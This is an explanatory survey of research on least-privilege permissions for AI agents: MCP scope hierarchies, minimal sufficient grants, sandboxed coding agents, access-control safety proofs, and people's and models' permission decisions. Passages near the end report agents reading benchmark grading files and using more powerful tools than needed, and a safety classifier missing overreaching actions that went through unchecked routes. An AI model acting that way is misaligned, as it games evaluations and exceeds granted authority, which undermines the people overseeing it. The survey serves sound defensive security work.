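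The researchers compared a logic-based policy language with role-based access control and with a system where owners grant access to individual objects. All three could do the job safely, although the last two needed an extra component to store facts about the groups. In 1,000 simulated eight-hour periods, the policy language needed only a small, constant amount of extra storage, while the other two needed many times as much as the messaging data itself. Services with fewer than 100 users could need more than 2,000 roles, and on average roles outnumbered users by more than 14 to 1. Role-based access control was expressive enough, but with so many roles it no longer saved administrators any work.

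Listing the Acme contracts takes ten grants per task. An attribute rule takes one entry per task, but somebody must first label the company's 800 signed contracts. If writing a label takes roughly as much work as writing a grant, the rule saves nine entries per task, and after 89 tasks it has saved more work than the labeling took.

A company that wants only an Acme summary once a quarter would take 22 years to reach the point where labels save work, so it should list the files. If it wants the same summary for all 50 customers, it reaches that point in the second quarter. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the ten contracts before each task, which would favour labels if counted, and the work of updating a label whenever a contract is signed or lapses, which would favour the list.

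## What agent tasks have been measured to need

How well a tree can express the permissions agents need depends on facts such as how many branches a typical task touches and how many unneeded files those branches contain. No public study reports these figures for agents doing real work. Researchers have instead measured how well vendors' permission catalogues fit plausible tasks, what office applications request, and how coding agents perform under restrictions.

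### MCP's rule on scope hierarchies

Many agents connect to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents find and call tools. A service offers its tools through an MCP server, where a user can authorise an agent through OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the specification on permissions, requires servers to "account for scope hierarchies, where a broader scope implies narrower ones". For example, if a scope for managing files includes reading them, an agent with that scope shouldn't need a separate one to read a file.

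Authorisation is optional for MCP servers, so the rule affects only some of them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 2,428 of 7,973 live remote servers, about 30 percent, used OAuth. Another 29 percent used fixed tokens or keys.

The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends that agents start with few scopes and request more as they need them. When a server refuses a call, it should list the scopes the call requires. The agent's software then requests a new token that covers both those scopes and the earlier ones. This keeps permissions small only if the agent can identify the smallest sufficient scope, and Xu measured how often one exists.

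### Comparing grants by what they authorise

Xu used Google's and Microsoft's published tables of the permissions that authorise each call. Google's table covers 23,852 methods in 517 APIs. Of the methods that need a scope, 46 percent accept any one of several scopes, and one method accepts any of 73. Microsoft's table covers Microsoft Graph, the main programming interface to Microsoft 365 services such as mail, files and calendars. It has 22,305 entries, or *bindings*, that connect 919 permissions to endpoints, the addresses that accept calls.

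The comparison ignores the names of permissions and looks only at the operations they allow. If M(s) is the set of operations that permission s authorises, a grant F of one or more permissions authorises

A(F) = the union of M(s) for every s in F.

A grant F is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(F). F is smaller than another grant G if A(F) is strictly contained in A(G). A *minimal sufficient grant* lets the task finish, and no smaller grant does.

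A task can have several. Suppose a task needs only operation a, and the catalogue has these scopes:

```
X authorises { a, b }
Y authorises { a, c }
Z authorises { a, b, c }
```

Z isn't minimal, because X and Y both allow less. X allows b but not c, and Y allows c but not b. Neither contains the other, so Xu calls them *incomparable*, and the task has no single smallest grant.

If the scopes form a strict tree, a task can't have two minimal grants neither of which contains the other. All the scopes that authorise an operation overlap, so in a tree they must be nested, and one of them is the narrowest. Every sufficient grant must include that scope or one that contains it. Taking the narrowest scope for each operation therefore produces a grant that lies inside every other sufficient grant. A task that does have two such minimal grants shows that the catalogue isn't a tree, at least around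 that task.

Xu generated tasks from the tables. A Google resource task consists of all the methods for one resource, and a Graph task consists of endpoints whose paths begin with the same two components. Xu then computed every minimal sufficient grant for each task:

| Catalogue and type of task | Tasks | Share with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, application acts for a signed-in work user | 493 | 29.8% |
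| Graph, application acts on its own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods for one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of 2, 3 or 5 methods from one API | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

Google's lower rate is consistent with its finer scopes for each service, according to Xu. An agent that treated the scopes as a hierarchy could find a unique smallest grant for nearly all the Google tasks, but would fail to find one for about three in ten Graph tasks.

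### Incomparable grants can still be easy to rank

Reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, has two minimal sufficient grants:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods it authorises | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services it reaches | 10 | 27 |

An administrator who worries about leaks might prefer `bigquery`, because it reaches fewer services. One who worries about damage might prefer the read-only scope. (Xu identified methods that change something from their names and the type of web request they use, which may be why a read-only scope appears to include 61 of them.)

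On Graph, an application that has to list and create OAuth permission grants can use `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. At least one of the 11 endpoints isn't among the 355, and in Xu's test a single such endpoint is enough to make the two permissions incomparable. Most administrators would still choose the one that reaches 11, so the share of tasks with no smallest grant overstates how often an administrator would have trouble deciding.

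Xu also compared incomparable grants by how many operations they allow, how many of those operations change something, how many services they reach, and whether they include administrative functions. In 28.7 percent of the Google pairs, and in 23.4 and 15.7 percent of the pairs in the two main Graph modes, each grant was smaller than the other on at least one measure. In nearly all the other pairs, one grant was no larger on any measure and smaller on at least one, so a cautious administrator would have a clear choice.

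Microsoft assigns each permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the levels often don't distinguish between two permissions. Both permissions in the OAuth example are at level 4. In the two main Graph modes, the levels were equal for 67.4 and 74.4 percent of incomparable pairs. They were also equal for about 61 percent of pairs in which one grant was plainly smaller. Much of the problem is therefore that the scale has only four levels.

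### Permissions that reach into several services

Xu sorted the incomparable pairs by cause. The grants crossed service domains, each reaching a service the other didn't, in 46.0 percent of the Google pairs and in 33.1 and 27.8 percent of the pairs in the two main Graph modes. For example, one permission might cover calendars and mail while another covers calendars and contacts. A task that only reads a calendar could use either, but would also get access to mail or contacts it doesn't need.

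These percentages don't measure the share of tasks that cross branches. In this example, the task stays within one service, but the permissions cross branches. Each of Xu's tasks comes from one Google API or one group of Graph paths, so the tasks provide little evidence about jobs that combine several services, such as reading a contract and then sending an email.

Differences in granularity accounted for more of the Graph pairs, at 60.7 and 66.9 percent. Typically, one permission gave coarse control over a narrow area, while the other gave finer control over a wide one. The remaining 5 to 13 percent of pairs in each catalogue resembled the BigQuery case, where one grant covered more operations and the other let its holder change more.

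A vendor could remove any of these cases by adding a permission. If A and B are the sets of operations that two incomparable grants authorise, then

T ⊆ A ∩ B,

because both grants are sufficient for the task. A new permission for exactly A ∩ B would be sufficient and smaller than either. In the calendar example, it would cover calendars only. But the new permission would sit below two permissions that still overlap, so the fix gives the task a smallest grant without turning the catalogue into a tree. Vendors may also be unwilling to maintain every such permission, especially one that combines parts of several services.

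### Requesting one scope at a time

An agent that requests scopes gradually, as MCP recommends, might end up with more access than if it had planned the whole task first. Xu tested this on 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight methods, each within one Google API. Choosing the narrowest option at every step produced a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8 to 99.5 percent of cases. Even choosing the widest minimal option at every step produced an excessive grant in only 5.5 percent of cases.

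That supports MCP's approach for services with fine scopes. Xu didn't run the same test on Graph, whose table lacks the necessary structure, or on workflows that combine several APIs. The test also counted the scopes an agent collected but didn't measure how long it kept them. Keeping scopes longer than necessary was the problem in the CreepScope experiments.

### Six models choose a grant

Xu also gave six frontier models, each from a different vendor, a task and a list of grants sufficient for it. In one test, every option was minimal. When the models saw only the names of the permissions, they chose the grant with the fewest operations 54.6 percent of the time and the one with the most 20.6 percent of the time. When told how many operations each grant authorised, they chose the one with the fewest 79.9 percent of the time.

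In a second test, models had to choose the grant that added the least authority from a mix of minimal and larger grants. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0 percent of 1,708 decisions, but chose the grant with the fewest operations in only 74.1 percent. In 22.1 percent of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen grant on all four measures and better on at least one.

A benchmark that checks only whether the grant was minimal would therefore give the models a nearly perfect score and miss these worse choices. The minimal grants for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel permit anywhere from 6 to 265 operations. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, but MiniScope's solver, for example, returns only one set of scopes, so the user has nothing to compare it with.

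The models had an easier job than a deployed agent, which has to write its own permission request and could ask for too little or for a scope that doesn't exist.

### What the tables leave out

The main limit of Xu's results is that the tasks came from the vendors' tables. They are plausible groups of operations, but nobody observed an agent performing them. If real agents mostly read mail and calendars, the share of their tasks with no smallest grant could be much higher or lower than the share across all resources in a catalogue.

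The tables also don't show limits on individual resources, so a grant that is minimal in Xu's sense could still open all 8,000 of the company's files, as with MiniScope. Xu argues that adding these limits could only make more permissions incomparable. That is true for a fixed set of permissions, but more tasks wouldn't necessarily lack a smallest grant, because a permission that covers the right method might not cover the right file, which would leave fewer permissions to choose from.

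*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a user who connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools, but the token allows roughly 40, including 16 that can make changes, across all of the user's repositories. A table of methods would show the unnecessary tools but not the unnecessary repositories.

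GitHub also offers tokens that can be limited to reading one repository. Such a token would be enough for the summary, but the user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. Parkinson and colleagues use this example to argue that an agent's permissions should expand and shrink between tasks.

### What Microsoft 365 applications request

While Xu's study shows what vendors make available, *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examines what Microsoft 365 applications request. The researchers found 8,232 add-ins in Microsoft's marketplace and added applications from several other sources, including those installed at their university. They could obtain both a usable description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 applications, so their results may not represent the rest.

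Each of these applications requested between 1 and 32 permissions, and the number varied widely even among applications with similar purposes. Almost 40 percent of AI translation applications requested a single permission, while others with similar functions requested 10 to 20. This suggests that many requests reflect the developer's choices more than what the job requires.

To find unusual requests, the researchers grouped applications by description into 24 topics and used three methods to compare each application with others in its group. All three methods flagged 139 applications, or 13 percent. These methods can flag requests that are unusual but not excessive, and they miss excessive requests that most similar applications also make. Two notification tools that asked to read Teams conversations received low anomaly scores because other notification tools often requested the same access.

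The researchers inspected eight flagged applications by hand. They write that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions of the individual applications support this for only four. One of the four was a holiday tracker that could change every user's calendar in the organisation. Another was a project management platform that could change how users prove their identity at login. Of the other four applications, one requested too few permissions, one had broad permissions that its functions could explain, and two used only permissions limited to a particular team or chat.

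With Microsoft's *resource-specific consent*, an owner of two Teams groups can let an application use one but not the other, much like a subtree grant on a single folder. Of about 2,800 applications in the Teams store, only 347 listed any such permission. The detection methods flagged some applications for using these permissions because the permissions were so rare. Microsoft's catalogue can therefore express narrower access than many developers request, at least within Teams.

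For other data, the narrower option may be missing or impractical. Mindomo, a mind-mapping application, requests `Files.ReadWrite.All`. It needs somewhere to store its maps, but the permission covers every file in the organisation.

Longo and colleagues compared applications' permissions with their descriptions but didn't record which permissions the applications used. Their results are evidence of over-granting, but they can't show the smallest grant that would have been enough. Most of the applications also perform a fixed set of functions, whereas the permissions an agent needs change with each request.

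### Coding agents under restrictions

Another way to learn what tasks need is to take permissions away and see which tasks still succeed. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, did this with a test framework called Boundary-Bench. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts per task at each of three levels of restriction:

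1. The agent ran as root, the all-powerful administrator account, with no restrictions on files or the internet.
2. The agent ran as an ordinary user.
3. The agent ran as an ordinary user with no way to gain further privileges. It could write only to its workspace and a few temporary folders, and could connect only to an approved list of 205 internet domains and its own vendor's service.

At the strictest level, every agent succeeded less often and cost more. Success rates fell by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5). Costs rose by between 16.0 and 167.3 percent, with the largest increase for Grok 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5's cost rose by 21.4 percent.

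Some of the drop in success was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks became impossible. Six required writing to a protected folder, for example to install a program in /usr/local/bin, and the seventh required access to a blocked website. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5 percent as root to 66.9 percent as an ordinary user and 65.1 percent at the strictest level.

#### The effect of the file system

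The study doesn't isolate the effect of restricting files, because the strictest level adds limits on files, the network and privileges at the same time. Together, these added limits lowered scores on the 82 solvable tasks by an average of only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the move from root to an ordinary account. But an ordinary user normally can't write to system folders, so the 5.6 points probably include some effect of file permissions.

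Records of refused operations give a rough indication of what agent tasks need. Among 2,051 attempts with complete records at the strictest level, 500 ran into a network restriction, 283 into a limit on privileges and 158 into a file restriction. File restrictions were the least common of the three, but they made six tasks impossible.

The file restrictions also applied only to writing. Agents could read files everywhere, so the study doesn't show what would happen if an agent could read only the ten contracts it needs. Every task also had the same boundary. Supporters of task-specific permissions would have allowed writes to /usr/local/bin for the task that had to install a program there.

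#### Working around a refusal

The benchmark includes a reference solution for every task. For 50 of the 82 solvable tasks, the reference solution still worked under the strictest restrictions, and the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. For the other 32, Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new solution that respected the restrictions, and the success rate fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. Before running an agent, a company could predict which tasks new restrictions will disrupt by checking whether existing solutions still work under them.

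On the two tasks studied in detail, each run 100 times at the strictest level, the median cost roughly tripled. Nearly all the extra cost came from agents building substitutes for things they couldn't reach, for example by compiling tools from source code. The agents learned about the restrictions only from error messages, so a clear list of permissions might have saved some of this work.

Restricting where an agent can write also caused problems when other programs looked for a file in its standard location. In one task, most agents built the database program SQLite in their workspace, but every agent failed the benchmark's original test because it checked only the standard locations. When the researchers extended the test to the workspace, the success rate rose from zero to 80.6 percent. Plan 9's private name spaces likewise had to follow shared conventions so that programs could find the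 files they needed.

### Logs of agents at work

Benchmarks can't show how often ordinary tasks cross branches, because researchers choose the tasks. The tasks used to test PAuth have the same limitation, and so does the synthetic dataset that *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) uses to test models that predict permissions. Measuring how often ordinary tasks cross branches requires logs of deployed agents.

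*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) is the largest suitable collection, with 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud coding agents in 40,565 public repositories, including sessions that failed. The logs contain 28.5 million tool calls with their arguments, and about 40 percent of the calls are file operations such as viewing, editing and searching. The paper doesn't report how many folders each session touched, but one could estimate this from the logs.

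Other collections are smaller or leave out the necessary details. Richards and colleagues describe one that removes tool inputs and another, covering 13.5 million conversations at Microsoft, that reports only totals. A third, SWE-chat, has full logs of nearly 18,000 conversations, but only from developers who chose to install a logging tool. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) uses 7,581 sets of proposed code changes to study how people and agents work together, not permissions. *Agentic Much?* (2026) mentions a single change by GitHub's Copilot agent that affected 16 files in 13 folders, which shows that scattered work happens but not how often.

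Even a complete coding log would provide only part of the evidence needed. A repository is usually one branch of a company's resource hierarchy, so a session that touches 13 folders may need only one grant on that repository. The Acme task crosses departments and ends with an email, and no public log covers that kind of office work in enough detail.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that an agent's own log can also miss files, because when the agent runs a script, the log records the command but not the files the script reads. Their system records every file, program and internet host at the operating-system level, including those a script uses. It added no significant delay in their tests, so the approach could be practical for deployed agents.

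A log of an agent's run shows what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. Bühler and colleagues ran coding agents on 77 benchmark tasks, three times each. Among tasks where all three runs passed, they found that agents did something unrelated to the task in 18 percent of cases and read the benchmark's grading files in 7 percent. A system that copied its permissions from the logs of that 7 percent would give agents access to the answers in those files.

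### The missing measurement

A useful study would record real office tasks and work out which resources each one needed. Researchers could rerun each task in a copy of the company's systems, removing access to one resource at a time. If the agent still finished correctly, it didn't need that resource, though it may have found a substitute. The researchers would have to repeat each run, because agents can solve the same task in different ways.

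They could then calculate how well the company's tree fits each task. Let R be the set of files a task needs, and let C(k) be the smallest number of files that k grants can open while still covering R. For the Acme contracts, the result is:

| Number of grants, k | Files the agent can read, C(k) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 6 | 82 |
| 8 | 46 |
| 10 | 10 |

With fewer than five grants, at least one has to cover two departments, which only a grant on the root can do. Five grants can cover the five Acme folders. Each further grant lets the administrator replace a grant on a 20-file folder with grants on its two contracts, which removes access to 18 unnecessary files.

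If C(k) fell close to the number of needed files after one or two grants in most real tasks, ordinary trees would be enough for most reading and writing. If it stayed high until the administrator had listed nearly every file, the case for labels, links or task-specific trees would be stronger. Researchers would also need to record whether anyone could have named the files before the task began, because a short list doesn't help if the agent has to search to find out which files belong on it.

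The logs would have to connect each access to a task and record the permissions the agent held. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, treats permission information as a separate, optional feature of a log. If the agent uses an employee's account, the company's existing records may not distinguish the files the agent opened from those the employee opened.

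## Whether people and models can keep richer policies correct

Even if researchers measured exactly which files each task needs, somebody would still have to write the permissions and keep them correct. Defenders of hierarchical namespaces can accept that attributes, relationships and rules about operations describe the Acme task better, and still argue that a coarse grant everyone understands is safer, because people can't foresee the effects of richer policies and will get them wrong.

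The oldest support for this argument is a mathematical proof that nobody can always foresee what a set of permissions will lead to.

### Whether a right can leak

A list of permissions shows who may read a file today. Working out who might be able to read it next month is harder, because employees can share files, join groups and hand over ownership. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman called this the *safety problem* and proved that no procedure can solve it for every system.

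Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". The table changes only through *commands*, which check for certain rights and then make basic changes, such as adding a right or creating a file. For example, a sharing command might check that Dana owns a file and then add "read" to the agent's cell for that file. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands can add it to a cell that lacked it.

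Owners can usually share their own files, so the answer to whether a right can spread would nearly always be yes. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first removing trusted people from the table, then asking whether the right can spread without their help.

The proof works by making the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of symbols, a current state and a head that reads one cell of the tape at a time. Invented users s1, s2 and so on stand for the cells of the tape. Each has a right to itself named after the symbol in its cell, and "own" links it to the next user. If the tape reads W X Y Z and the machine is in state q at the second cell, the table looks like this:

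```
        s1      s2      s3      s4
s1      W       own
s2              X, q    own
s3                      Y       own
s4                              Z, end
```

Suppose the machine, in state q and reading X, must replace X with V, enter state p and move left. A single command can replace X and q with V in s2's rights over itself and add p to s1's rights over itself. Other commands handle rightward moves and create another user when the machine needs more tape. The right named after the machine's final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it will reach its final state, so none can solve the safety problem for every table and set of commands.

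In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper and an oddity in its definition of a leak. If an agent can read a file in the morning, loses access at noon and regains it at one o'clock, the original definition counts regaining access as a leak. Tripunitara and Li prefer to count only rights that were missing at the start, but they show that the problem remains unsolvable under that definition too.

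### Restrictions that make the problem solvable

Despite the proof, people can still show that a particular system is safe, and some restricted kinds of system have a general procedure for checking safety. Harrison and colleagues identified two such kinds. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with identifying another in the same year.

| Restriction | Time needed to decide | What the company gives up |
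|---|---|---|
| Each command makes only one basic change | Manageable (polynomial) for a fixed set of commands | Creating a file and recording its owner in one command |
| No command creates users or files | Probably exponential in the size of the table | New users and files |
| The system fixes the rules for passing on rights | Proportional to the size of the system | Writing its own commands |

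A permission system can look simple and still fall outside the easy cases. Unix, for example, violates the restriction to one change per command because creating a file also makes its creator the owner.

Attribute systems face a similar trade-off. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies Next Generation Access Control, a standard that links users and resources to attributes in a graph and grants access through paths in that graph. The paper shows that if each command makes only one change and the supply of users, resources and attributes is finite, the safety problem is solvable but coNP-complete, so it can still become impractical for large systems.

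Their algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility, but common business rules bring it close to its worst case. Companies often make attributes mutually exclusive, so that the employee who prepares paychecks can't also authorise them. With ten groups of three exclusive attributes, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to choose one from each group, and with twenty groups there are about 3.5 billion.

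Rules about sequences of calls can also become impossible to analyse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) considers agent policies that count earlier events. If a policy language allows two counters that can rise and fall, and rules that test whether each is at zero, no procedure can tell for every policy whether it would ever block anything. The paper also describes a narrower language in which counts can only grow. That language can still cap what an agent sends to each recipient, so it could express the manager's limit of one email, but it couldn't reduce a spending total when a shop refunds a purchase.

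For systems outside the solvable cases, engineers can still search for leaks. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes programs that look for a sequence of changes ending in a leak. If such a sequence exists, a thorough search will eventually find it, but if not, the search may never end.

These results support trees less than they may appear to. The table in the 1976 proof contains only single permissions, with no attributes or rules about arguments. All the difficulty comes from the commands that change those permissions. A tree can have such commands too, since moving a file into a shared folder changes who can read it.

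The most useful restriction on an agent is to stop it from editing grants, labels and links, or moving files between folders. Its permissions then change only when other people or programs change them, and tools such as Cedar's policy analysis can check the current rules.

Preventing leaks also doesn't help when the original grant is too broad. An agent granted access to all of each Acme folder can read files it doesn't need, even if no right leaks.

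### How people manage file permissions

The practical argument is that people make mistakes when rules interact. Reeder, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Expandable Grids for Visualizing and Authoring Computer Security Policies*. Windows XP showed file permissions as a list of rules, which users could view only one at a time. If one rule allowed access for a group and another denied it to a member, the user had to work out the result. The researchers built a grid, with people along one side and files along the other, that showed the combined effect of the rules. In a study with 36 participants, people using the grid did far better on a broad range of tasks than those using the Windows interface.

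The underlying permissions were the same in both conditions, so much of the difficulty came from the display. But a better display can't fix everything, because the way the system resolves conflicts between rules can also affect accuracy. *More than Skin Deep* (2011), by Reeder, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, compared two methods. Windows lets a denial override a permission. The alternative gave priority to the rule with the narrower scope, so a permission on one file could override a denial on its folder. Among 54 participants, the choice of method significantly affected accuracy in five of six tasks, and the results favoured giving priority to the narrower rule.

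Both studies used files in folders, so they are also evidence that people struggle with trees that have exceptions. They complicate the case for letting forbid rules always win, as Cedar does, because people may expect a specific exception to override a prohibition.

Laboratory tasks can't show which policies people want in ordinary work. Smetters and Good (2009), in *How Users Use Access Control*, analysed more than ten years of records from a company's document-sharing systems. Employees rarely changed access settings, but the policies they did create were quite complex. Most documents presumably kept their initial access settings, which favours a tree with sensible defaults, but the complex exceptions favour a more expressive system. Agent tasks resemble those exceptions, so a company that uses agents heavily would have to write complex policies every day.

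Tags are the closest thing in these studies to the labels on the Acme contracts. In *Tag, You Can See It!*, Klemperer, Liang, Mazurek and colleagues (2012) asked 18 people in a laboratory to tag photos and decide who should see them. Tags that participants had written to organise their photos produced reasonably accurate access rules, and tags they wrote with access in mind produced significantly more accurate ones. Participants understood how the rules worked.

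The study compared two kinds of tags, so it can't show whether tags work better or worse than folders. It is evidence against the claim that ordinary people can't handle attributes at all. But each participant tagged photos for their own purposes, while a company needs several departments to agree on what "signed" means.

All four studies tested only people, who set permissions for other people, and the newest dates from 2012. No participant had to write a policy for a program that would choose its own steps and finish its work in ten minutes.

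### Google Drive's return to one parent

Google also chose simplicity over expressiveness in Drive, on a much larger scale. Drive once let users put the same file in several folders, and Zanzibar could evaluate the resulting permissions. From 30 September 2020, Google stopped letting users add an item to more than one folder, saying this would simplify Drive's folder structure and sharing model. Users who want a file to appear elsewhere can create a shortcut, which points to the file but doesn't give anyone access to it.

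The decision is good evidence that a capable permission engine isn't enough by itself. When a file has one parent folder, a user who wonders why a colleague can open it has only one chain of folders to check. But Google's explanation gives the reason for the decision without data on how many mistakes users made before and after.

The simpler structure also makes it more awkward to grant access for tasks whose files are scattered across folders. If the company kept its contracts in Drive, an employee could fill a folder with shortcuts to the ten Acme contracts, but sharing that folder with the agent's account wouldn't let the agent open them. The employee would have to share each contract separately or share all five customer folders, including everything else in them.

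### People deciding what an agent may use

Systems can ask people to approve requests as they come up rather than write policies. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how well people do this. They recruited 205 people in the United States and discarded two invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a calendar or a travel booking service. They could choose to always share, share once, refuse once or always refuse.

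Five of the 20 questions included data that the tool didn't need, and every question came with a warning that the agent might ask for too much. The researchers listed the data each tool needed. No participant's choices matched those lists completely, and 18.7 percent of participants matched them at least 90 percent of the time. Participants over-granted considerably more often than they under-granted. In total, 3.0 percent never shared unnecessary data, while 8.9 percent never withheld necessary data.

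Participants shared unnecessary data more often when they misunderstood what the task required. They shared it about 78 percent of the time when they mistakenly thought it was needed, and still shared it about 38 percent of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary.

The requests were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own data. But participants granted too much even though they only had to answer simple questions about one kind of data at a time, with no folders to navigate or rule language to learn. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't produce correct permissions. A request for a whole folder would be just as easy to approve and would expose more.

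Users seldom refuse real permission prompts either. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted about 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But if users approve nearly every request, the prompts take a lot of their attention for each bad request they stop.

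### Predicting what people would choose

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model could make decisions for the user. Their system gave OpenAI's o3-mini a person's earlier decisions, some background about the person, and predictions based on people with similar preferences. The system predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly.

The test used only the answers "always share" and "never share". Of its 7,563 decisions, 69 percent were to share, so a program that approved everything would have been right 69 percent of the time. The model did slightly worse, at 66.9 percent, when it had none of a person's earlier decisions. Adding the person's decisions from one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

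The complete system would also have shared 15.2 percent of the data that participants had chosen never to share. It could reach 94.4 percent accuracy by answering only when it was confident, but it handled only 25.9 percent of requests that way and left the rest to the user. Automating a quarter of the decisions would still save people some work and might leave them more attention for the difficult ones.

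Accuracy in this test means agreement with the user. If a user would share a passport number with a service that doesn't need it, a model that correctly predicts this reproduces the excessive permission. Predicting preferences can reduce interruptions, but least privilege also requires someone to determine what the task needs.

In Claude Code, Anthropic instead had models judge the agent's proposed actions. According to Tu and Tu, the company found that its classifier missed 17 percent of 52 selected actions that went too far. In an outside stress test, the miss rate was as high as 81 percent, and the classifier didn't check 36.8 percent of the actions. Some of those unchecked actions changed files through routes that didn't trigger a check, a problem that rules attached to tools also have.

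### Predicting what a task needs

An agent's task usually arrives as text, so a model can read it and choose permissions before the agent starts. Noyan tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (September 2026). The dataset contains 600 synthetic tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task has a label listing which of 15 permissions it needs, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

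Noyan measured exposure by giving each of the 15 permissions a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions reduced this total by 27.9 percent on average. Adding the classifier, which chose permissions for each task, raised the reduction to 84.4 percent.

The department limits are a fair stand-in for granting access by branch. They are easy to understand, but they left 72.1 percent of the weighted exposure in place, because a department's permissions have to cover everything its agents might do. The classifier did so much better that easier administration alone can't justify simple limits.

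But the measure also counts removing permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent. The classifier left 21 percent of tasks without at least one necessary permission, and combining it with the department limits raised this to 23 percent. Before the experiment, Noyan had set the standard that a system for practical use should leave fewer than 10 percent of tasks with a missing permission and have an average precision of at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions.

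Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, was given six examples. It left only 11 percent of tasks without a necessary permission, but it gave 42 percent at least one unnecessary permission, compared with 23 percent for the trained classifier at the comparable setting. A company could choose between the two based on whether it worried more about interruptions from missing permissions or exposure from unnecessary ones. Surapani and colleagues likewise recommend judging such systems by wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent.

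Some of the over-grants happened because the permissions were too broad. At the setting Noyan recommends, permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants, and it covered sensitive and harmless records alike. Noyan argues that the company needs separate permissions for different kinds of data, and that a better classifier can't solve this problem. A richer set of permissions might therefore be easier to assign correctly, contrary to the usual objection. It wouldn't obviously fix the under-grants, though, which were spread almost evenly over 12 permissions.

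Noyan's third layer of control is better evidence for keeping policies simple. This layer was a set of rules against risky combinations of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests. When Noyan applied these rules to the department limits without the classifier, they blocked 28 of the 90 tasks in the data and analytics department. All 28 needed web requests, but none needed to read an uploaded file. The rule against that pair removed web access anyway because the department's limit included both permissions, so two parts of the policy that were each reasonable alone failed when combined.

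### Coding agents and file permissions

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) sets a more detailed test. Its benchmark, AuthBench (not the PAuth benchmark of the same name), contains 120 command-line tasks. A model sees the instruction and the environment and must write a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions, and automated checks tested whether the agent could finish its task and whether an attack would succeed.

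Frontier models often left out permissions the task needed while also granting unused or sensitive ones. A general instruction to grant less would therefore have made the omissions worse. Giving the models more time to reason didn't solve the problem, but made each more consistent in its own kind of error. Some models wrote broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others wrote tight policies that broke the task.

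The policies in AuthBench are lists of files with three kinds of permission, much like those on a Unix system. Noyan's 15 permissions are simpler still. An expressive policy language therefore can't explain the models' errors in either test. The hard part was working out what the task needed, and a company has to do that whether it writes the policy as grants on a tree, attribute rules or tuples. A subtree grant hides this difficulty because it covers whatever the author forgot, along with everything else in the branch.

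These tests are also harder than the one in which Xu asked models to choose from a list of grants that were all sufficient. Where a service publishes the necessary tables, an administrator could therefore have ordinary code produce the sufficient options and ask a model or a person only to choose among them.

Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into two steps. The model first simulates the task and writes a policy meant to cover everything the task might need. It then checks whether the task justifies each entry and whether the file is sensitive. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8 percent for models that tended to be too strict, and made attacks less successful for every model tested.

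### Training agents to use less

A company could also accept somewhat broad permissions and rely on the agent not to use the excess. Current agents don't reliably avoid using it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30 percent of the scenarios.

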